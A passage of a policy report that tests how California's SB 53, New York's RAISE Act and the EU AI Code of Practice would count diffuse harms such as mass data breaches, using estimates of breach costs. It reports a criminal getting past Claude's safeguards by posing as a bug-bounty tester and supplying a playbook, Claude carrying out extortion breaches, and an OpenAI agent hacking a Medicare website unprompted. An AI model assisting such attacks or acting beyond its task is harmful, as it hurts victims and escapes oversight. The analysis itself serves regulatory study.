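Suppose the gang that robs the health insurer picks the target, reads the model's progress every evening and tells it what to try next. The clause on cyberattacks and crimes doesn't cover this attack, because the model carried it out under human supervision. For the same reason, the clause generally doesn't cover a model that helps a person hack. The weapons clause doesn't require the model to act unsupervised, so it can cover a model that helps a person make a nerve agent.

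An earlier draft of SB 53 treated hacking more like weapons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the July version, lists the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" among the bill's dangerous capabilities. For theft and extortion, that version required only that human intervention be limited. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), reports that legislators had narrowed the bill's definitions and made other cuts to address opposition.

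It is hard to tell who is supervising today's models, since a criminal can type one instruction and come back a week later to a folder of stolen records. The act requires the model to operate with no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, but it doesn't define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether choosing the target is enough. A court might well decide that the criminal only started the attack, especially since the act requires courts to read it liberally in line with its purposes. But a developer could respond that choosing a victim is some kind of intervention. On either reading, the theft is oddly less likely to count the more closely the criminal supervises the model.

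The clause on evading control doesn't help much. A model that does what a thief wants isn't evading its user's control. If the thief tricked it past its safeguards, the thief, not the model, arguably evaded the developer's control.

### Whether stolen data is lost property

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property". The definition is circular, but it rules out the argument that only physical things count. Money taken from a bank account clearly qualifies, and a ransom payment probably does too.

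Medical records are more difficult. The insurer may own its database as a business asset, but the thieves only copied it, so the insurer still has every record. Whether copying counts as damage or loss could depend on whether it makes the database worth less. The patients are in a weaker position because they probably don't own the insurer's file on them in any ordinary sense, and the privacy they lose doesn't look much like property.

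The July draft would have counted damage to "rights in money or property". That wording better fits the ordinary costs of a breach, such as lawyers, new bank cards and credit monitoring, because victims lose this money without anyone stealing it. The enacted text covers only damage to property or its loss, and it excludes any fall in the value of shares, so a drop in the insurer's share price would not count.

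These details can decide whether a theft meets the threshold. Suppose the theft of 100 million records costs each victim $30 on average, made up of $8 in stolen money, $7 in fees and $15 in time and worry. The full loss is $3 billion. If only stolen money and fees count, the loss is $1.5 billion, which still meets the threshold. If only stolen money counts, the loss is $800 million, which is below it.

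Two exclusions also matter for privacy. The law leaves out both lawful activity by the federal government and risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model.

### New York's two versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has two quite different versions. The governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

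The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had no single-incident clause. It defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property, that a developer's model caused or "materially enabled". A thousand thefts of $1 million each could have qualified if the model carried them out without meaningful human intervention. The original also prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the total harm from many smaller crimes could, on paper, have kept a model off the market.

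It also handled warning signs differently. Developers would have had to report unauthorised use of a model, or a model acting on its own in ways no user requested, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The first small theft in a series might have met that test.

The amending bill repealed this article and inserted a new one, according to New York State Senate records. The definition in force from January, given in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), is almost word for word the same as California's. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, also points out that the revised wording specifies harm from a single incident.

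| Text | People dead or seriously injured | Money | Counting rule | Person uses a model to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Can count |
| SB 53, enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | One incident | Excluded if the person's oversight is meaningful |
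| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | None | Excluded if the person's intervention is meaningful |
| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | Same as SB 53 | One incident | Same as SB 53 |

Legislators in both states widened their laws by lowering the number of victims required, but narrowed them by tightening the rule for counting harm. The counting rule matters far more for diffuse harm. A thousand thefts of $1 million do serious damage, but the enacted wording stops anyone from adding them up.

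New York requires faster reports. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that the act's duties add to those in other laws, so a hacked company must still follow the ordinary rules on notifying people whose data it has lost.

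### Europe's definition of systemic risk

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

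Most diffuse harms fit this definition fairly well. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy, personal data, equal treatment and the rights of children, and a model can affect all of these through millions of small uses. In the copy published by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, Recital 110 of the act's explanatory preamble lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. A recital creates no duties, but it helps judges interpret the articles.

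The words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" exclude some harms, somewhat as an uplift test would. The act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider could reasonably argue that the wording excludes phishing, which many weaker models can do, but not break-ins that only the best models can carry out.

A ruling on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives a hint about how European judges may read "systemic" in the AI Act. DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk “systemic”?* describes the case. Amazon argued that a marketplace can't create systemic risks because it isn't part of a system of interconnected institutions in which failures spread, as banks are. The EU's court disagreed and held that a risk is systemic if it could affect a significant part of the population. The AI Act has its own definition,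 so the ruling doesn't settle what the word means there. But judges who used the same reasoning would care much more about how many people a model harmed than about whether it harmed them all at once.

### Risks outside the mandatory four

The act's definition is too general for a developer to test a model against, so in July 2025 independent experts completed a more detailed guide, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The drafters describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the act, in a statement included with the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute.

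Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code, lists them as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider a wider list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes.

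Civil society groups wanted more of the wider list to be mandatory. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* criticized the third draft, from March 2025, for letting companies choose whether to set risk tiers for risks including discrimination, privacy, personal data and child sexual abuse material. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the act itself gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. The final Code still leaves these risks out of the four mandatory risks, but companies have to consider them because they are risks to fundamental rights.

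For a risk such as mass loss of privacy, a company that has signed the Code must do the following:

1. List the risks that the model might pose, drawing on the wider list, past incidents and near misses, and information from the EU's AI Office.
2. Analyse each risk and decide whether it is systemic for this model.
3. If it is, write scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and monitor the model after release.
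4. Set criteria for how much of the risk is acceptable. For the mandatory four, these must include measurable tiers based on capabilities. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.
5. Apply the criteria with a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

The Code can block a model's release over a diffuse harm such as loss of privacy, but only if the company first decides that the harm is a systemic risk. The company has the most freedom in making this decision. If it decides the risk is systemic, it can't release the model until it finds the risk acceptable, as with biological weapons. Otherwise, it only has to describe to the AI Office how it identified risks.

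The option to use criteria other than capability tiers suits privacy well, since the harm depends so much on how people use a model.

METR's template lists factors a company might use to make the choice, such as how fast a harm develops, how easily society can remedy it and whether it could cascade. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats similar factors as strict conditions, so a slow, remediable harm automatically fails them. Under METR's template, the same harm could still qualify if it were large enough.

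### Incident reports under the Code

The Code's reporting rules have a much lower floor than the American laws. When its model contributes to a serious incident, even indirectly, a company must send an initial report to the AI Office within these limits:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack.
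- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

A single death is enough to count. A theft of records from one clinic might also qualify, regardless of the financial loss, as a serious cybersecurity breach or a violation of data-protection rules. The Code doesn't exclude attacks that a person directs.

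A report must also include related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the company may combine them in one report. These rules don't change which incidents qualify, but they could help officials see when small incidents are part of a campaign.

All of this depends on the company finding out that thieves used its model. The Code calls for companies to check police reports, news stories and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report problems. That should work reasonably well for a large breach that makes the news, but will probably work badly for a theft from a small clinic that doesn't know what software the thieves used.

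### How OpenAI translates the laws

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet these legal requirements. The document serves as OpenAI's published framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

The only figures in OpenAI's definition come from American law. The definition includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. The word "includes" leaves room for other harms, but the document covers only the Code's four mandatory categories, none of which is for privacy, discrimination or children. OpenAI may have considered these risks and decided that they weren't systemic, as the Code allows. The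 public document doesn't give OpenAI's reasons.

European law has nevertheless widened the range of harms OpenAI covers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, is now one of the four categories in its legal document. The Code requires measurable tiers for each mandatory risk, but OpenAI gives none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, which may be true for a harm that builds up over millions of conversations.

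The cyber category is also broader than California's. It covers models that make attacks easier for criminals or increase their impact, even when a person directs the attack. OpenAI divides the category into three tiers. At Tier 1, a model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help to active operations that use known methods. One example is "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". Tier 2 closely follows the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, which covers automating and scaling up attacks, and Tier 3 follows its Critical threshold.

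A campaign against several organisations appears at the bottom of OpenAI's scale, alongside generic questions about attack methods. The tiers are supposed to track the risk of severe harm, and ten attacks do roughly ten times the damage of one. The low placement would make sense if the tiers measured only skill, since attacking ten clinics with a known technique takes no more skill than attacking one. Volume has some effect on the tier, because a model that automated such campaigns could reach Tier 2. But OpenAI doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires, so it's hard to tell how much difference the higher tier would make.

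### When several intrusions are one incident

Neither California nor New York defines "incident". Insurers have argued about a similar question for decades, because many policies limit the payout for each event, and a disaster can look like one event or several. Insurance contracts therefore contain aggregation clauses, which specify when separate losses count as one.

The two main kinds of clause use the words "one event" and "one originating cause". In *Axa v Field*, a 1996 reinsurance case, Britain's House of Lords said that an event happens at a particular time and place and in a particular way, while a cause can be much looser, such as a continuing state of affairs or somebody's failure to act. English courts usually decide whether losses came from one event by looking at how close they were in time, place, cause and human intention.

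Insurance disputes over the attacks on the World Trade Center show how much the wording matters. One group of hijackers, following one plan, hit two neighbouring towers within about 20 minutes. Some insurers had used a form that grouped all losses from one cause or a series of similar causes, and American courts treated the attacks as one occurrence under that form. In 2004 a jury found that the attacks were two occurrences under the contracts of nine other insurers, which had no such definition. In 2013 an English court upheld a ruling by arbitrators that the attacks were two events for reinsurance purposes.

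Suppose one group uses one model to attack 20 hospitals. Three patients die at each, and each hospital loses $60 million. The totals, 60 deaths and $1.2 billion, exceed both of California's floors, but the harm at each hospital is far below either.

| What the group does | "One event" | "One originating cause" |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a records supplier that all 20 hospitals share and shuts them down on the same night | Probably one | One |
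| Uses the same software flaw against each hospital in turn, over six weeks | Probably 20 | One, because of the shared flaw or plan |
| Finds a different weakness at each hospital over a year | 20 | Arguably one, because of the shared plan |

The originating-cause test could apply even more broadly. If 20 unrelated gangs used the same trick to get past a model's safeguards, the failure of those safeguards might be the originating cause of all their crimes. The model's existence alone is probably too remote a cause, since otherwise all crimes committed with a popular product would count as one incident.

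"Incident" seems closer in meaning to "event" than to "cause". SB 53's reporting rules support this reading, because they call for "the date" of an incident, while the EU Code calls for start and end dates. The bill's drafting history also supports it. The July draft covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would almost certainly have included the six-week campaign. The legislature later removed "scheme" and "course of conduct", and a court could infer that it meant to exclude such campaigns. But the committee's September list of changes doesn't mention this removal, so it may not have been a considered decision.

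The attack through the shared supplier is probably one incident, but the six-week campaign probably isn't. Even the supplier attack would count only if the group let the model act largely on its own. The broader reading is still arguable, because SB 53 refers to a model "engaging in conduct", which can go on for weeks, and requires courts to interpret the act liberally.

The clause may matter less than this suggests when a developer sets thresholds. The law covers foreseeable risks, so the developer has to consider the worst single incident its model could cause. A model that can break into 20 hospitals one by one may also be able to break into their shared supplier, in which case the developer should treat the risk as catastrophic anyway. The clause matters most for models that are good only at small, repetitive crimes, and for incident reports, which depend on harm that has already happened.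 After the six-week campaign killed 60 people, SB 53 might not require the developer to report any of the 20 attacks.

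## Testing the definitions on mass data breaches

Past data breaches can show which harms capability thresholds count, although a breach cannot itself cross a threshold, because thresholds describe models. The question is whether, if a new model made a past breach easy to repeat, the damage would be severe enough to call for stronger safeguards under the definitions that companies and legislators have written. Five breaches make a reasonable test. Attackers carried out two of them without AI and two with it, and in the fifth an AI agent broke into a government website that nobody had told it to attack.

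### Two breaches without AI

In 2017 hackers took records on about 147 million people, including Social Security numbers, from the American credit bureau Equifax. Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* that the company's settlement was capped at $700 million. They tried to estimate what such breaches cost the people whose records are stolen, as well as the company.

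In February 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes insurance claims for American hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the stolen data included diagnoses, test results, payment details and Social Security numbers, and that disruption to payments and prescriptions lasted for months. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare ups data breach estimate to 190 million people*. Healthcare Finance News' *190 million people affected Change Healthcare cyberattack says UHG* reports that medical practices also lost income because they couldn't get claims paid, and that the American Medical Association warned some could go bankrupt.

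Change Healthcare first told the US health department that its breach had affected more than 500 people, which was probably a placeholder. It then raised the figure to 100 million, 190 million and finally 192.7 million, according to Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025). The last revision came 17 months after the attack. A developer required to report such an incident within 72 hours or 15 days would not have had a usable total by the deadline.

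### Three breaches with AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. They included healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and sorted the data it found. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic mentions thousands of individual records but doesn't say how many people were affected in total or whether anyone paid.

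The largest of the three thefts was in Mexico, where an attacker broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, according to Gambit Security, an Israeli company that found the attacker's conversations with Claude. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* summarises Gambit's technical report. The stolen data included 195 million tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and several million property records. Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity, in response to more than 1,000 prompts. The attacker also built a tool that sent stolen data to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers.

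The attacker claimed to be looking for flaws in return for a legitimate reward. Claude resisted at first, objecting that an honest tester wouldn't need to delete logs. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, which got past the safeguards, according to Claims Journal (2026).

Some of this is disputed. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, which is hard to reconcile with Gambit's account. Gambit also had a commercial interest in the story, as it released its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Still, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes the case as better documented than an AI-assisted spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed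 in November 2025, because investigators recovered a forensic record.

The Australian breach was much smaller. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by another agency. This timeline comes from government documents covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. The deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026), and the government has since published it.

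### The break-even loss

A single division shows how much harm each person must suffer before a breach reaches a severity floor:

loss per person needed = severity floor ÷ people affected

A breach affecting 150 million people would reach the $1 billion floor in the California and New York laws if the average loss were about $6.67 per person. To reach $100 billion, the lowest possible reading of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions of dollars", the average loss would have to be about $667.

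| Breach | People affected | Loss each to reach $1 billion | Loss each to reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare | 192.7 million | $5.19 | $519 |
| Equifax | 147 million | $6.80 | $680 |
| Mexican agencies | At most about 130 million | $7.69 | $769 |
| MediSecure | 12.9 million | $78 | $7,752 |

The row for Mexico uses the country's population, because the 195 million tax records must include companies, dead people or duplicates. The other two AI cases have no row, because Anthropic didn't publish how many people the extortion campaign affected and the Medicare agent apparently exposed nobody's data.

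The table includes MediSecure, an Australian company that handled electronic prescriptions, to show how a fixed monetary floor applies to a smaller country. In 2024, hackers stole the company's data on almost half of Australia's population, and it went into administration, according to SBS's *Albanese says MediSecure hack 'very significant'*. Equifax lost records on a similar share of Americans, but each Australian would have to lose more than eleven times as much as each American for the MediSecure breach to reach the same floor.

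### What an exposed record costs its owner

Alkarmi and colleagues estimated losses in two stages, starting with the cost of identity theft to victims. They pooled six waves of an American crime survey, from 2008 to 2021, which gave them 41,091 people whose details a thief had misused. For each survey year, they added up unrecovered money, legal fees, time victims spent resolving the problem (valued at the average wage) and the cost of treatment for distress.

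In 2021 dollars, the average loss was $1,110 in 2008, $853 in 2014, about $245 in both 2016 and 2018, and $296 in 2021. The researchers attribute much of the fall to chip cards and better fraud detection, though the survey's sample also changed in 2016. A few large losses raise these averages, and most victims lost no money that they couldn't recover.

However, few people whose data is stolen become victims, so the second stage is to estimate how many do. The researchers did this in two ways.

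The low estimate compares the typical monthly number of identity theft victims in the six months before a breach with the number in a six-month window starting two months after it. The monthly number was 179,889 higher after the Equifax breach. Over six months, that is about 1.08 million extra victims, who at $244.40 each bring the cost to $263.8 million.

The high estimate uses a model in which all identity theft draws on a common pool of breached records. A record's value to criminals falls by 20% every month, and the model assigns victims to a breach according to how many of the remaining records came from it. This method attributes 6.95 million victims and $1.72 billion in losses to the Equifax breach.

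The two estimates work out to $1.79 and $11.70 for each person in the files, on either side of the break-even figure of $6.80. The Equifax breach would reach $1 billion if about 2.8% of the people exposed became victims at the 2018 cost. The low estimate implies a victim rate of 0.7%, and the high estimate implies 4.7%.

Neither estimate is a firm bound. The low figure might be too high, because the rise after the breach could have had other causes and the researchers had to interpolate between survey waves. The high figure has a worse problem. When Alkarmi and colleagues applied the same model to a 2009 breach at Heartland, a payments company, it gave an impossible 171.8 million victims from 130 million records, in a period when the survey found between 12 and 17 million victims a year. The Equifax result is less absurd, but it would still make one breach responsible for over a quarter of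 the country's identity theft in the following year, which seems high.

The total also depends on which losses count. In 2018 only $118 of the average $244 loss was money that victims never recovered, and almost all the rest was their time. If a court counted only the money, the high estimate for Equifax would fall to roughly $830 million, below the floor. But the study excludes fraud that banks refunded, which is still a loss to the banks. Adding those losses could put the total back above $1 billion, so it is fair to call Equifax a borderline case.

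The breach falls well below a $100 billion threshold. If all 147 million people had become identity theft victims at the 2018 cost per victim, the total would have been about $36 billion. Even at the much higher 2008 cost, more than 60% of them would have had to become victims to reach $100 billion.

The Change Healthcare breach reaches the lower floor differently, through UnitedHealth's own loss of $3.09 billion. That is $16 for each person in the files, three times the break-even figure, without counting patients' losses. Some of it may not qualify under the enacted California wording, which covers damage to property or loss of it but not business losses in general. Much of the documented harm also came from the outage, since the company said in January 2025 that it knew of no misuse of the stolen data. A thief who copied the same 192.7 million records but left the payment system running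 might have caused very little documentable loss.

### The results on the four tests

The table shows whether the harm from each breach would count under each definition if a future model made that breach repeatable. Both dollar columns are versions of the severity floor.

| Breach | Domain | Floor: $1 billion | Floor: $100 billion | Counted as one incident | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Cyber | Borderline | Fails | Passes | Only if a repeat is larger, cheaper or open to new kinds of attacker |
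| Change Healthcare | Cyber | Probably passes | Fails | Passes | Same as Equifax |
| 17 organisations | Cyber | Fails on known figures | Fails | Probably fails | Probably passes, on cost and scale |
| Mexican agencies | Cyber | Unknown | Almost certainly fails | Passes for the tax authority alone | Probably passes, on cost and scale |
| Medicare portal | Cyber; loss of control | Fails | Fails | Passes | Unclear |

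All five breaches fall within a domain that OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover, since both list cyberattacks. Anthropic doesn't list them, so it would have no threshold specific to these breaches. Beyond domain, most of the results depend on the minimum harm each framework requires. None of the five breaches comes near OpenAI's minimum. Google DeepMind doesn't define "severe," so the term could include both Equifax and Change Healthcare or exclude both.

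The extortion campaign falls far short of even the $1 billion floor. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. To reach the floor, each organisation would have had to lose about $59 million. A large hospital group could lose that much in a long outage, but this criminal stole data and threatened to publish it instead of locking the victims' systems.

Even if a breach fails in the table, the model behind it may still have met a threshold, since a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold through what it can automate, regardless of what any particular theft costs.

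### One intrusion or several

The breach of Mexico's tax authority could qualify on its own under a single-incident clause, if the losses were large enough, even though the wider theft involved nine agencies. The attacker exploited at least 20 separate weaknesses over some weeks, so a court would probably treat the whole theft as several events. But the tax authority alone held the 195 million taxpayer records, according to Thomson Reuters, and counting the other eight agencies would add little to the number of people affected.

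The 17 organisations had no such common store of data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an attacker who used Claude in a break-in at one software vendor and took data belonging to thousands of the vendor's customers. That breach affected more than a hundred times as many organisations as the extortion campaign, yet, like the attack on the hospitals' shared supplier, it began with a single intrusion and would probably count as one incident.

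The American condition that a model act without meaningful supervision could exclude the thefts in Mexico and in the extortion campaign, because criminals directed the work in both. The Medicare agent would meet the condition most easily, since it went after the portal without instructions to do so, yet it is the only one of the three AI cases that exposed no personal data.

### What AI added

The Equifax and Change breaches are a baseline for uplift because they show what attackers could already do without AI help. Another theft of 147 million records would be "net new" under OpenAI's criteria only if it were cheaper or carried out by someone who could not have done it before.

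Mexico looks like an example of that. Check Point attributes the whole campaign to a single operator, while Live Science refers to a small group, but either is very few people for a campaign against nine agencies. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. As examples of speed, it says one group went from first access at a software company to bulk theft of its data in hours, and took about three hours to turn one stolen developer credential into full control of a victim's cloud systems. Anthropic believes campaigns like those it disrupted would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

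This evidence is limited because nobody ran the same attacks without a model, so the comparison depends on investigators' judgement of how long people would have taken. Anthropic also describes the 2026 cases as the most notable ones it found, not as typical misuse. Still, an investigator doesn't need a precise figure to see that a lone criminal had help if he ran 17 extortions in a month.

A model can also make each successful theft more harmful. A stolen archive is of limited use until somebody reads it, and reading one used to take a lot of work. In Mexico, GPT-4.1 turned the contents of 305 servers into thousands of reports, and in the extortion campaign Claude picked out the details most likely to frighten each victim. In their central calculation, Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of cyberattacks and some of their chances of success, but they hold the harm from each success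 fixed. Their formula allows that harm to change, and for data theft it probably should.

The models in these cases were not always the strongest available. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, before OpenAI began treating released models as High in cybersecurity. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines but none on its Fable or Mythos models. In that period, one group got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records, and took millions of payment card records from a technology provider.

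Anthropic attributes this to strong safeguards on Mythos. If Anthropic is right, the cases support applying such safeguards more widely. But criminals may also have had little need for a better model. In that case, a threshold set at the frontier of capability would come too late for mass data theft, because models well below it are already good enough.

### What the dollar totals leave out

The figures above leave out almost all distress. Alkarmi and colleagues did try to include it, which many earlier studies had not, by counting doctor visits ($133 each), therapy sessions ($89) and courses of medication ($54). But few victims seek treatment, so the average for 2018 was 64 cents, and untreated distress was counted as zero. This omission can change a result. The low estimate for Equifax is about $736 million short of the $1 billion floor, or $5 for each person in the files. If the average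 person would have paid $5 to avoid the worry, Equifax would reach the floor even on the low estimate. The enacted American wording almost certainly doesn't count worry this way, and whether a legislature should is a separate question.

A money total is a poor measure of the harm from blackmail. In the extortion campaign, Claude drew up "profit plans" that included demands on both the organisations and the individuals whose data the criminal had stolen. In one mock-up that Anthropic published, the plan is to threaten an organisation's major donors with disclosure of their donations. A victim's payment adds to the total, but if the victim refuses and the criminal publishes a medical history, the total doesn't change, even though the victim may be much worse off.

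The harm also varies greatly from person to person within one file. According to SOCRadar, the Mexican data reportedly included sensitive details tied to victims of domestic violence. Averaging the harm over 130 million people would hide any harm to those victims.

Some stolen data, such as a date of birth or a past diagnosis, stays useful for decades because nobody can change it, whereas a bank can replace a card within days. Thomson Reuters reports that the attacker in Mexico also sought national identity numbers and the private keys behind the government's electronic signatures. An agency can revoke a key once it knows about the theft, but an identity number is meant to last for life.

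The high estimate assumes that a stolen record loses 20% of its value to criminals each month, which leaves only 7% after a year. That rate suits cards far better than identity numbers, but the model applies it to every record. Alkarmi and colleagues acknowledge that their low figure for Equifax may hide a higher cost from exposed Social Security numbers. They also argue that thieves gain less from each new breach because so many people's details are already circulating, which would explain why Equifax did less measurable damage than smaller, older breaches. If so, the measured cost of a breach falls partly because earlier breaches have already done the harm.

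Spies who steal personal data may never take money from the people it describes. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian state espionage, that stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The group also took guest information from hotel systems and combined it with data from guests' devices to choose targets, particularly Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Such files are valuable because they help spies find particular people, and their theft harms a government or an army more than the people listed.

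The Equifax breach may belong in the same category. In 2020, American prosecutors charged four members of China's military with the theft. If they took the records for intelligence and never sold them, the rise in identity theft after the breach had some other cause, and the estimates of $263.8 million and $1.72 billion both measure the wrong harm.

The only non-financial harm that the American floors count is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. People seldom die because their records were stolen, but they can die when an attack stops a hospital from working. The interruption at Change Healthcare affected prescriptions and the income of medical practices across the country for months. If it had led to one death for every 3.8 million people in the company's files, for instance because a patient couldn't get a drug in time, the total would have passed 50. National statistics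 would not show 51 extra deaths over several months, because about 8,000 Americans die on an ordinary day. Investigators would have to find the deaths case by case in the records of the hospitals and pharmacies that the attack had disrupted.

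## Many small attacks added together

After one large breach, investigators can usually count the stolen records and add up the company's bills. The total harm from a hundred thousand small thefts has to be estimated, because victims never report most of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola and colleagues, July 2026) estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. Most of that would come from attacks that cost each victim $250,000 or less.

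### How the calculation works

Anterola and colleagues apply the expected-harm formula, attempts times chance of success times harm per success, in five steps:

1. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack, from phishing for passwords to the compromise of a whole country's systems.
2. They estimate the expected harm from each type in a world without AI.
3. They estimate it again for attackers who can use a particular AI model.
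4. They subtract the first estimate from the second for each type and add up the differences.
5. They multiply the result by an exposure factor for how openly the developer releases the model. Public access counts as 1. Open weights, which anyone can download and modify, count as 2, and use only inside the company counts as almost 0.

In one line:

AI-added harm = exposure factor × sum over attack types of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

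Take email fraud against businesses, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or a boss and persuades an employee to send money. Anterola and colleagues assume 2 million attempts a year without AI, of which 17% succeed at $250,000 each:

2,000,000 × 0.17 × $250,000 = $85 billion

They then assume that AI leads to 15% more attempts, or 300,000, and that 20% of these succeed:

300,000 × 0.20 × $250,000 = $15 billion

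Their total includes this $15 billion, which counts only the extra attempts, although their general formula also covers criminals who were already active and now write better emails. If 20% of all 2.3 million attempts succeeded, the harm would be $115 billion, an increase of $30 billion. The estimated increase therefore doubles if experienced fraudsters use the model too. Some of them surely do, so the published figure is probably low on this point.

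### A baseline of $500 billion

The ten types add up to $500 billion a year without AI, according to the GovAI report *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026). The report reviewed 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. It then made its own by scaling up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals to the whole world and adding global spending on cybersecurity. Individuals lose about $200 billion a year, businesses lose another $200 billion, including what they spend on repairs, and extra defence costs $100 billion. The 90% interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

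The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, from 859,532 complaints. Anterola and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since many victims never complain. The 2025 figure was 26% higher, at $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That year the FBI also counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time, and PPC Land reports $893 million in losses from 22,364 complaints that referred to AI. That count doesn't measure uplift, because some of those frauds would have happened without AI, and many victims can't tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them.

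The size of the baseline determines how much AI has to increase crime before the added harm reaches a given level.

| Yearly cybercrime without AI | Rise that adds $1 billion | Rise that adds $10 billion | Rise that adds $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $500 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Lukosiute and colleagues point out that a 20% rise could come from criminals using existing methods more efficiently. That rise would add $100 billion, which meets the lowest possible reading of OpenAI's severity floor. OpenAI's wording doesn't rule out counting a yearly total.

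But they also conclude that nobody could detect such a rise directly in the available data. The uncertainty about the baseline alone spans $900 billion. A developer could contribute to severe aggregate harm for years without any crime statistic showing it, and a critic could accuse a developer of doing so without being able to prove it.

The baseline also includes spending on security software, so if companies buy more of it because they are afraid of AI, the measured harm goes up even if no attack follows. Lukosiute and colleagues exclude business interruptions, deaths, stolen intellectual property and lost trust because these are harder to measure.

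### What public access would add

Anterola and colleagues get the following results for public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview. The last row combines attacks through unknown software flaws, attacks through suppliers, disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise.

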